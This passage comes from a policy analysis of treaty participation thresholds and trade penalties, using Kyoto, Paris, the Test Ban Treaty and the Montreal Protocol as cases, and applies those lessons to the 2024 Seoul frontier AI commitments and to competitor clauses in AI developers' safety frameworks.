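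Researchers can avoid part of this problem by following one treaty over time to see whether ratifications speed up as their number nears the threshold. Even then, an approaching deadline or election could be the cause of any speed-up.

Other features of a treaty seem to have little connection with ratification. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements and found no statistically significant relationship between the share of signatories that had not ratified and the amount of verification, the presence of compliance procedures or the number of sides. They did not test thresholds. Drawing on individual cases and earlier research, they argue that ratification depends mostly on domestic politics. The United States, for example, needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate to ratify a treaty. The same selection problem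 applies to their result, since negotiators may ask for less verification when they expect domestic opposition.

### Kyoto: how Russia became pivotal

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding emission targets for industrialised countries. Article 25 required ratification by 55 parties before it could take effect, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The parties met the first condition easily, in May 2002, but did not meet the emissions condition until late 2004.

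The United States had produced 36.1 per cent of the emissions that counted towards the threshold. In July 1997 its Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set targets for rich countries without also committing developing ones, and in March 2001 President Bush rejected the protocol. The protocol could still enter into force, because the other industrialised countries had 63.9 per cent between them, 8.9 percentage points more than it required. Without Russia's 17.4 per cent, however, they had only 46.5 per cent. Russia could therefore block the protocol alone, which it could not have done while the United States was willing to join.

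Japan, with 8.5 per cent, was in almost as strong a position. If it had refused, the remaining countries together would have had 55.4 per cent, and another refusal, even by Australia with 2.1 per cent, would have kept the treaty from taking effect.

Russia obtained two benefits after it became pivotal. In November 2001 the parties raised the credit it could claim for managing its forests from 17.63 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that this would help speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November 2004, which took the total from 44.2 to 61.6 per cent, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005.

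These concessions had little to do with the cost of complying. Russia's target allowed it to emit as much as in 1990, and its emissions had fallen by roughly a third since then as its economy shrank, so it expected to have permits to sell. A country with almost nothing to lose by joining could still win concessions because the others could not start without it. How much Russia gained is debatable. The extra forest credits were of limited use because it already had a surplus of permits, and it joined the World Trade Organization only in 2012.

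Kyoto partly supports the theory. Russia joined, as the theory predicts a pivotal country will. But the standard models assume that a pivotal party accepts an agreement whose terms are already fixed. The Kyoto parties had left important details open, so a pivotal country could use its position to change them.

### Paris: fast entry into force and modest obligations

Article 21 of the Paris Agreement of December 2015 also required 55 parties and 55 per cent of emissions, but the share was of global greenhouse gas emissions, not only those of industrialised countries. This made any one country less important. China had about 20 per cent and the United States about 18, so even if both had refused, the others could have reached the threshold with the remaining 62 per cent.

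The two countries joined the agreement together in September 2016, and it entered into force on 4 November, less than 11 months after its adoption. The timing was partly deliberate, because Donald Trump, who had promised to pull out, was a candidate in the American election four days later. Early entry into force would delay a withdrawal, since Article 28 bars a party from giving notice until three years after the agreement enters into force for it.

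The Paris Agreement is weak evidence that thresholds overcome free-riding, because joining it required little. Each country must submit a new emissions plan every five years, but it writes the plan itself and has no legal obligation to meet the target in it. President Obama could join without asking the Senate partly because the agreement contained no binding emission targets. Membership also grew past the minimum until almost every country had joined. This fits Barrett's suggestion that most thresholds reassure countries that are already willing.

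The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, returned in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, but the agreement stayed in force for everyone else. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to start, unless its own terms say so. An ordinary threshold therefore keeps a country from being bound before enough others have joined, but the country can still be bound after most of them leave. Models in which every member remains pivotal assume that the treaty ends if membership falls below the threshold, and most treaties have no such clause.

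### The Test Ban Treaty: forty-four vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in September 1996, and almost 180 states have ratified it, but it has never entered into force. Article XIV requires ratification by all 44 states listed in an annex. These states had taken part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors.

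The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specific states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, on the grounds that the United States had never ratified.

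The test ban's drafters listed states that had to ratify because the treaty would have been worth much less to the others without the states that could build nuclear weapons. Britain, China and Russia especially wanted India, Pakistan and Israel included. India objected that the requirement put pressure on a sovereign state to join a treaty it had rejected, and it refused to sign. Any listed state could block the treaty by not ratifying, and being listed gave it no incentive to join.

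The threshold explains only part of the failure. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against, when approval needed two-thirds. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite this vote as an example of domestic politics that treaty design cannot fix. With a lower threshold the treaty would probably have been in force for decades, but the United States might still be outside it.

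The list does make the remaining ratifications less attractive. A state's ratification brings the treaty into force only if it is the last one missing. With nine missing, ratification by Egypt or China alone would not be enough, so each can wait for the others.

The holdouts from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already have much of what it would give them. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, only North Korea is known to have carried out nuclear explosions. The international sensor network that signatories set up under the treaty is already running, and it detected those tests. A threshold gives holdouts a reason to join if other states will hold back only once it is met, but here the others have held back anyway. The holdouts mainly lack a legally binding ban and on-site inspections, which no state can request until the treaty enters into force.

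The signatories have also kept the clause, although Barrett's argument about renegotiation might lead one to expect them to remove it. The treaty can be amended only after it enters into force, so they would need a separate agreement to start without the holdouts. Some of them are presumably reluctant to be legally bound while the United States, Russia and China are not. A threat not to proceed unless the threshold is met can therefore be credible for reasons other than the signatories' determination to carry it out.

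### Protection for members or an early start

Thresholds that are high or that require particular parties to join protect members, but they let important rivals delay the agreement or demand payment. A low threshold avoids this but may leave members bound while the parties whose behaviour matters most to them stay out. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in July 2017, is an extreme case. It required ratification by any 50 states and entered into force in January 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

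| Agreement | Needed for entry into force | Time from adoption or opening | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties and 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years 2 months | Russia, after the US rejection |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties and 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | Under 11 months | Nobody |
| Test Ban Treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | Each of the 44 |
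| Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 states | 3 years 6 months | Nobody |

Delay can defeat an agreement even when nobody tries to block it. In 2012 the parties to the Kyoto Protocol adopted an amendment setting new targets for 2013 to 2020, which three-quarters of the parties had to accept before it could take effect. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. Some parties had kept to their targets voluntarily, but the threshold was met too late to assure any of them that others would be bound at the same time.

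A treaty can require ratification by particular states and still enter into force quickly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. (McEvoy and colleagues mistakenly say that the requirement included all five nuclear powers of the time.) The three named states wanted the treaty, and it entered into force in March 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. France and China, which were not named, stayed out until 1992. If the drafters had named them too, the other members might have waited more than twenty years.

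## How did the Montreal Protocol deal with countries that stayed out?

The Montreal Protocol restricted its members' trade with countries outside it, and it offered developing countries extra time to comply, and later money, if they joined. Governments adopted it in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which filters out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. It controlled chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Countries outside the protocol mattered because, as the OECD points out, these chemicals do the same damage wherever they escape.

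### A threshold that gave outsiders no reason to join

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16* set two conditions for the protocol to enter into force on 1 January 1989. At least 11 states had to ratify it by then, and together they had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. If both conditions were not met by that date, the protocol would enter into force 90 days after they were.

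The required number of ratifications was easy to reach. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* lists Mexico as the first state to ratify, in March 1988, and the United States as the second, in April. By mid-October, 12 states had ratified. Reaching the required share depended on the large economies, and seven members of the European Community ratified together on 16 December. The protocol entered into force on schedule with ratifications from 29 states, less than 16 months after its adoption.

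A country or bloc with more than a third of world consumption could have kept the protocol from taking effect by not joining. China, India and South Korea lacked the share to do this, and none of them had joined when the protocol took effect. After that, the threshold gave them no further reason to join. The drafters had dealt with countries that stayed out in a separate provision, Article 4.

### What Article 4 did to outsiders' trade

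The original text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, tightened the restrictions in stages:

- Within a year of entry into force, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members.
- From January 1993, developing countries inside the protocol could no longer export the chemicals to non-members.
- Within three years, members had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those products from non-members within a year of the list taking effect.
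- Within five years, they had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards that a factory had cleaned with a CFC solvent.

The protocol used an accounting rule to discourage richer members from exporting to non-members. It limited each country's consumption as well as its production, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Under the 1987 text printed in the *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1989), East Germany's law gazette, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members starting in January 1993. Suppose a country made 100 tonnes and exported 20. Its consumption would be 80 if the exports went to another member, but 100 if they went to a non-member, and it would then have to use less at home to stay within its limit. The version now in force, the Ozone Secretariat's amended *Article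 4*, instead bans all members from exporting to non-members as of the same date.

Article 4 also made it harder for an outsider to respond by building its own CFC plants. Members had to discourage exports to non-members of technology for making and using the chemicals. They also could not offer new subsidies, credit or insurance for exports of equipment that would help non-members produce them. Technology for recycling or replacing the chemicals was exempt.

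Members never banned products made with the chemicals but not containing them. In 1993 they concluded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage, and they asked their technical panel to keep the question under review. Such products can be hard to identify because, unlike a refrigerator that contains CFCs, a circuit board may carry no trace of the solvent used to clean it.

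Outsiders could also escape the restrictions without joining. Members could trade normally with a non-member if a meeting of the members found, from data the country had supplied, that it fully complied with the protocol's limits and trade rules. Colombia qualified in 1992, under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B*, and kept this treatment until its membership took effect in March 1994. A government with a slow parliament or a legal objection to the treaty could therefore avoid the penalty by following the rules.

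Under the amended article, a member country that has not accepted the limits on a newly added chemical also counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical. Poland and Turkey were in this position after the 1990 amendment, but ECOLEX's *Decision VI/4* notes that both submitted data showing that they had complied in 1993 anyway. Members could therefore extend the protocol without letting less willing members free-ride on the additions.

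### Time and money for developing countries

Article 5 let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. The country still had to reach the same final limits as the other parties, which the Kyoto Protocol did not require of developing countries.

Extra time wasn't enough for the largest developing countries. In London in June 1990, the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely, control more chemicals, and create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' compliance costs. Rich countries finance the fund in shares based on the scale for their United Nations contributions. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, puts their contributions up to July 2007 at $2.27 billion.

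Payments of this kind, in which some members compensate others for joining, are called side payments. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that they make penalties fairer. Some countries do little to protect a shared resource because they have little interest in it, and threatening them with sanctions forces them to pay for something others want.

But he also argues that side payments alone do little to solve free-riding. Each rich country had a reason to let the others pay, so the problem moved from getting rich countries to cut their own use to getting them to contribute to the fund. The protocol still needed a way to keep them all paying.

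### Who joined, and when

The following totals come from the dates in the Dutch database. They include the European Community in 1988 and, in 1992 and 1993, five new states that took over a predecessor's membership.

| Year | New parties | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 30 | Last year before entry into force |
| 1989 | 22 | Last year before the import ban |
| 1990 | 14 | Members agree to create the fund |
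| 1991 | 9 | China joins |
| 1992 | 23 | Last year before the general export ban; India and South Korea join |
| 1993 | 34 | Export ban begins |

China joined the protocol on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that each accepted the London Amendment, which contained the fund, on the day it joined. This is what one would expect if both governments had been waiting for the money. South Korea joined in February 1992 but did not accept the amendment until December, three weeks before the general export ban.

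Membership grew more slowly after 1993, since most countries had already joined. When Timor-Leste joined on 16 September 2009, the protocol and its parent convention became the first treaties in United Nations history to achieve universal ratification, according to the United Nations' *Treaties and Decisions*. South Sudan joined in 2012, soon after independence, and Palestine joined in 2019. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard* now lists 198 parties.

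### How a penalty changes the ten-developer game

In the earlier example with ten developers, adopting a safety practice costs a developer 3.5 and gives each of the ten a benefit of 1. Suppose every member now refuses to trade with outsiders, and each outsider loses 0.5 per member as a result. We assume for now that refusing costs the members nothing.

If *m* others are already in, a developer gets *m* + 1 − 3.5 by joining and *m* − 0.5*m* by staying out. Joining pays when

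*m* − 2.5 > 0.5*m*,

which means when *m* is greater than 5.

| Others already in | Gets by joining | Gets by staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

A developer does better outside when fewer than five others have joined, because the penalty is too small, but does better inside once six or more have, and its advantage grows with each new member. Economists call this a tipping game. It has two stable outcomes, one in which nobody joins and one in which everybody does. Barrett describes joining such a treaty as a coordination game, in which each country prefers to join if enough others do, although the problem the treaty addresses is still free-riding.

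With a threshold of seven, the agreement binds no one until enough developers have joined to pass the tipping point. When it takes effect, each of the three outsiders gets 3.5 and could get 4.5 by joining. All three join, and all ten developers end up with 6.5. Without the penalty, the same threshold left three outsiders with no reason to join.

If the threshold were four, membership would stall, because the fifth developer would get 1.5 by joining and 2 by staying out. If it were six, members would lose nothing by leaving. Seven is the lowest threshold at which staying in is strictly better than leaving.

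The penalty also removes most of the difficulty with threatening to abandon the agreement. If nine developers go ahead without the tenth, the tenth now gets 4.5 instead of 9. That is less than the 6.5 it would get by joining, so the nine no longer need to make the threat.

The penalty has to be large enough, though. If each outsider loses *t* per member, a developer does better by joining once *m* is greater than 2.5 divided by *t*. Since *m* is at most nine, a penalty below about 0.28 per member cannot bring in even the last developer. The penalty also does harm if the agreement stalls. With seven members and three outsiders, the ten developers get 35 in total, compared with 45.5 without the penalty.

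### When penalties cost the members something

Refusing to trade usually hurts both sides. Suppose each member loses 0.2 for every outsider it penalises. If six others have joined, a developer now gets 2.9 by joining, because it must help penalise the remaining three, and 3 by staying out. If seven others have joined, it gets 4.1 by joining and 3.5 by staying out. This raises the tipping point by one, so the threshold should be eight. The final outcome is unchanged, because once everyone has joined there is nobody left to penalise.

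The larger difficulty is that members might not carry out the threat. If nine are in and the tenth has decided to stay out, each member loses 0.2 by penalising it and achieves nothing. That is much less than the 5.5 each would lose by abandoning the agreement, but members would still rather not penalise it.

Barrett argues that leakage, the shift of a restricted activity from members to non-members, made the Montreal Protocol's threat to ban trade with non-members believable. If members stop making CFCs and an outsider expands its factories and sells them the chemicals or refrigerators full of them, the members bear the burden of restraint and lose much of the benefit, which makes acting alone less worthwhile. A trade ban stops this. In the example, suppose that each member loses 0.3 from leakage through one outsider. Penalising that outsider means a loss of 0.2 but prevents the loss of 0.3,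 so members gain by doing it whether or not the outsider ever joins.

The numerical example also illustrates Barrett's point about fairness. Suppose one of the ten gets no benefit from the practice. If the other nine have joined, it loses 3.5 by joining and 4.5 by staying out, so it joins and ends up 3.5 worse off than it would be without an agreement. The other nine could compensate it fully by paying about 0.39 each, which is less than the 1 that each gains from its adoption. The Multilateral Fund did roughly this for developing countries.

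### Were the trade measures really the reason?

Barrett regards the trade restrictions as the main incentive to take part, and he writes that members never had to impose them. That is true of the ban on products made with the chemicals, but harder to accept for the other restrictions. From January 1990, members were legally required to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, which then included China, India and South Korea. Colombia also needed an exemption, which suggests that members were applying the rule. The dates do suggest that few large countries stayed under the restrictions for long.

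He also writes that when Russia threatened not to comply, the other members threatened, more by implication than openly, to restrict trade with it, and that this worked. If so, the same penalty deterred both staying out and cheating.

The treaty's success has other explanations, and Barrett concedes that the circumstances were "unusually favourable". One is that protecting the ozone layer was well worth the cost to many countries individually, because damage to it would have caused many deaths from skin cancer and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) opens with a contrast that fits this explanation. The US Senate voted unanimously for the Montreal Protocol in March 1988 and later voted unanimously against a treaty like Kyoto. A country whose own benefit exceeds its cost doesn't need a threat or a participation threshold to make joining worthwhile.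 This may well explain why the United States joined, since it ratified before any of the trade bans applied.

Another explanation is that the companies that made CFCs could support the treaty, or at least had less reason to fight it, because they were also the best placed to develop and sell the replacements. The treaty created a market for the new chemicals as it closed the market for the old ones. But the companies' support depended partly on the treaty, because customers would have had less reason to buy a more expensive replacement while CFCs remained on sale.

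High benefits and willing manufacturers explain the early members better than the late ones. In 1988, China and India had the same science and the same prospect of substitutes as everyone else, but they waited until the fund existed. The fund cannot explain everything either, because 22 countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, joined in 1989, before the members had agreed on it. That was the last year before the import ban, which supports the trade explanation. But Australia, Austria and Iceland joined the same year and might have done so without any threat.

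We can't tell whether payments or trade penalties persuaded the largest late joiners. India joined two years after the London meeting and about six months before the general export ban, so both could have influenced its decision. Separating their effects would require comparing the Protocol with a similar treaty that had only one of them.

Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, provide indirect evidence, finding a statistical association between trade liberalisation and faster ratification of the protocol's amendments. Governments with more trade at stake may be quicker to keep up with their environmental obligations. But governments that favour international agreements in general may sign both trade deals and ozone amendments, which would produce the same pattern without any threat to trade.

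The most plausible explanation is that self-interest and cheap substitutes produced a large core of members early, and that penalties and payments then brought in countries that would otherwise have hesitated. The penalty could not have worked without that core. An import ban by 29 states that included most of the world's large consumers was a much more serious loss to an exporter than a ban by 11 small states would have been.

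### Tipping in the laboratory

Negotiators should choose a penalty if it turns a free-riding problem into a game that everyone wants to join, but people in experiments often don't make that choice. Barrett and Dannenberg (2017), in *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, let groups decide which of two games to play. One was a prisoners' dilemma, in which full cooperation would give the best result but each player gains by free-riding. The other was a tipping game, in which the best possible result might be lower but players could sustain a better result than they would get from free-riding.

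Many groups kept choosing the prisoners' dilemma even though free-riding put it at a disadvantage. Groups that eventually switched to the tipping game did better than those that never switched. Players seem to have been attracted by the higher total from full cooperation, or to have trusted one another too much. Negotiators might make the same mistake by holding out for an agreement that requires more of its members but has no way to keep them in.

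When trade penalties fail to secure cooperation, the parties can also lose trade they would otherwise have kept. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, studied players who could make cooperation on trade depend on contributions to a shared benefit, such as a stable climate. Trade cooperation is less vulnerable to free-riding, so in principle it can be used to encourage those contributions. Their theory shows that the link creates, at best, a coordination game, in which players are not guaranteed to settle on the good outcome. In the laboratory, linking the two helped or hurt depending on how much players stood to gain from trade compared with the shared benefit.

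Their later paper, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), compares players who link the issues individually with players who do so collectively through a binding agreement. Those who act individually again face a coordination game at best. A threshold addresses this weakness because no member has to penalise outsiders until enough others have committed to doing the same.

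### Climate clubs and the size of the tariff

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar design for limiting climate change. Members of his "climate club" would keep their domestic carbon prices at or above an agreed target and charge a uniform tariff on all goods from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making each product, so members would not have to work that out. A similar problem stopped the Montreal Protocol's last planned ban, and Barrett considers it almost insoluble for greenhouse gases because making nearly anything emits some.

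Nordhaus ran the model with tariffs between zero and 10 per cent and target prices between 12.50 and 100 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. With no tariff, countries free-ride and the average carbon price stays close to what they would choose independently. A small tariff is enough to sustain a club at a low target price. At a target of 100 dollars, even a 10 per cent tariff leaves the world average well short, because many countries would rather pay the tariff than adopt such a high carbon price. A more expensive practice also needs a larger penalty in the ten-developer game. The 2018 draft of Barrett and Dannenberg's *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* summarises Nordhaus's finding as showing that tariffs can bring full cooperation, partial cooperation or no help at all, depending on the tariff and on how much damage a tonne of carbon does.

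In the model, outsiders can't retaliate with tariffs of their own. Barrett thinks they might, especially if they consider the underlying agreement unfair, and that this could start a trade war. Heavier penalties are also less credible because they usually cost more to impose. Outsiders therefore have the most reason to doubt the threat of steep tariffs, which an ambitious target needs.

A complete embargo is not necessarily better. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in how much environmental damage they suffer. For some parameter values, the threat of an embargo held together a global agreement that would otherwise have collapsed. For others, it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. The ten-developer game doesn't capture this variation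 because all its developers are alike.

### Conditions for using trade measures elsewhere

The restrictions in Article 4 relied on features of the CFC market that an agreement on AI, or on anything else, might lack:

- Few companies made the chemicals, so governments knew whom to regulate and could see where new supply might come from.
- Customs officers could identify the chemicals and many of the products that contained them. The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes the reporting duties and the compulsory import and export licences that now support this. Where the link between product and chemical was invisible, members gave up.
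- Members held most of the market when the restrictions began. An outsider lost many customers and suppliers, and had few others to turn to.
- Outsiders could not easily replace what members withheld, partly because members also restricted help with building new plants.
- The restrictions protected members from leakage, so members had a reason to apply them even to a country that would never join.
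- Members could check whether an outsider was complying, and lifted the penalty if it was.

An agreement can restrict non-members and still fail to attract an important country. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, points out that the Basel Convention on hazardous waste and the convention on trade in endangered species also restrict trade with non-members. The United States joined the endangered species convention but has never ratified the Basel Convention, which allows members to make separate agreements with non-members. American companies can trade waste under those agreements, so the country loses much less by staying out than the general rule suggests.

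## What did developers promise at Seoul, and what do their policies say about rivals?

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set limits on the severe risks from their models, and not to develop or deploy a model that would exceed those limits. The promise did not depend on how many companies joined or on what anyone else did. But several of these companies' safety policies contain a competitor clause, which lets a company relax a safeguard if its rivals do not have it.

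### The text of the commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the promises on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* are voluntary and list three outcomes:

- Companies identify, assess and manage the risks of developing and deploying frontier models.
- They are accountable for doing so, which includes assigning roles and enough resources to the work.
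- They are "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments.

The first outcome contains the most demanding promises. Each company must set risk thresholds, the levels at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. It must explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and describe the safeguards that will keep its models below them. If no safeguard can do that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

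A risk threshold limits how dangerous a model may be and is separate from a participation threshold. The Seoul text has no participation threshold, so the promises would have applied even if only two companies had made them.

The Seoul text has no rule on non-signatories. Signatories may still sell to them, buy from them and share research with them, and the text does not cover what happens if a non-signatory builds a model that a signatory would have had to abandon. It also creates no body to check compliance and no penalty for a signatory that breaks its commitments.

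Companies choose their own risk thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They can base these thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise while accepting very different levels of danger. The Paris Agreement gives its members similar freedom.

Signing required little new from some companies. OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy the same year. If one developer had refused, the others could still have signed, so the pressure to join came from publicity and governments rather than from any risk that the others would abandon their restraint.

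### Who signed and who has published a framework

Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American. The other seven came from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI), South Korea (Naver and Samsung), the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) and China (Zhipu). Four more had joined by February 2025, two from the United States (Magic and NVIDIA) and two from China (01.AI and MiniMax).

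The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) describes the original sixteen signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". That overstates the group's coverage, because Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek were missing. None of them joined later, but they signed a separate set of Chinese commitments in December 2024.

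The signatories' only promise with a deadline was to publish a safety framework, a document setting out their risk thresholds and safeguards, by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, showed that seven signatories had no framework in March 2025. NVIDIA, one of the seven, published its framework later that year. xAI had only a draft at the time of the summit and finished it in August.

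| | Framework published by December 2025 | Related document only | Nothing published |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sixteen signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Four later signatories | Magic, NVIDIA | – | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Between six and eight companies failed to keep the promise, depending on how IBM and Samsung are counted. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without covering severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) counts eight of the twenty companies as having failed. The paper appeared in June 2026, but its total of twelve published frameworks dates from December 2025, so it would not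 include a company that published one in between.

All three Chinese signatories are among the defaulters, but so are companies from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Signing was a poor predictor of participation. An agreement with a threshold of fifteen companies would have entered into force if it counted signatures, but not by the end of 2025 if it counted frameworks.

### How strong the frameworks are

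In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on behalf of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, giving firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them all.

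Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and OpenAI was second with 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20, while Cohere was last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best provision among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54, so known methods could have closed much of the shortfall.

The overall scores warrant some caution because the criteria describe an ideal, which makes low marks likely in a young industry, and because SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Rankings also depend on what the assessor measures. The AI Lab Watch assessment gave Google DeepMind the same 20 per cent but Meta only 5, because it covered more than the written frameworks. Developers may also fail to keep written promises. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a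 model's testing.

One criterion corresponds closely to the strongest promise made at Seoul. It asks whether a company has a clear policy of putting development on hold when it cannot achieve the safeguards it needs. No company scored above 50 per cent, and only four reached that:

- OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its critical capability level, but did not cover withdrawing a model already in use.
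- Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models, with weaker wording about deployment.
- Meta committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The other eight scored 25 per cent or less. Counting the eight signatories with no framework, sixteen of the twenty had written down little or nothing that would commit them to stopping. They might still stop, but rivals would have had no basis for relying on them to do so.

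### What the policies say about rivals

The Seoul promise to abandon a model makes no exception for what competitors do, but several companies wrote one into their own policies. The table gives the 2025 versions for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and two versions for Anthropic, which has since changed its approach.

| Policy | What matters about other developers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements |
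| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | How much risk its model adds to that from competitors' models | A small addition can help justify deployment |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Whether their models already make a dangerous scenario possible | Meta's risk threshold applies only if its own model "uniquely" does so |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | One passes a danger level without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
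| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Whether all relevant rivals have strong safety measures, or none is close behind | Only then does Anthropic commit to delay |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. Before adjusting, it would confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit how far standards could fall in response to any single release.

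Stelling and colleagues found nothing like the Google DeepMind provision in version 2.0 of the company's framework, and the company did not publish a reason for adding it. Meta's test has a similar effect, though it doesn't mention safeguards. Meta's commitment to stop applies only if its model is the only one that can do something dangerous, so it no longer applies once a competitor's model can do the same thing.

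Whether such clauses are compatible with the Seoul commitments is debatable. Companies may define their risk thresholds using any "relevant risk factors", and a company could argue that these include the models already on the market. Companies may also change their approach if they publicly explain why. But they committed to abandon a model whose risks exceed the threshold, and that commitment is much weaker if a company can raise the threshold whenever a rival is careless.

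Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to a million dollars per violation. A developer that relaxed a safeguard under a competitor clause would presumably still be following its framework, although lawyers have yet to establish what counts as a violation.

### How Anthropic made pausing depend on its rivals

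Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Its competitor clause makes an exception if another developer goes ahead without such safeguards, in which case Anthropic might lower its own.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reversed the arrangement. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For the most advanced models, they call for a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states could not use the model to cause a catastrophe.

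Anthropic's commitments about competitors are in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July. They apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or those responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic commits to delaying the development and deployment of such a model in two situations.

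Anthropic's policy describes two cases in which it will delay. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and good evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as long as that takes, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that strong argument about its own model. Anthropic will then delay until its protection is at least as good as theirs.

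If one competitor is close behind and careless, neither commitment applies. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing anyway, but does not promise to. If a rival introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything.

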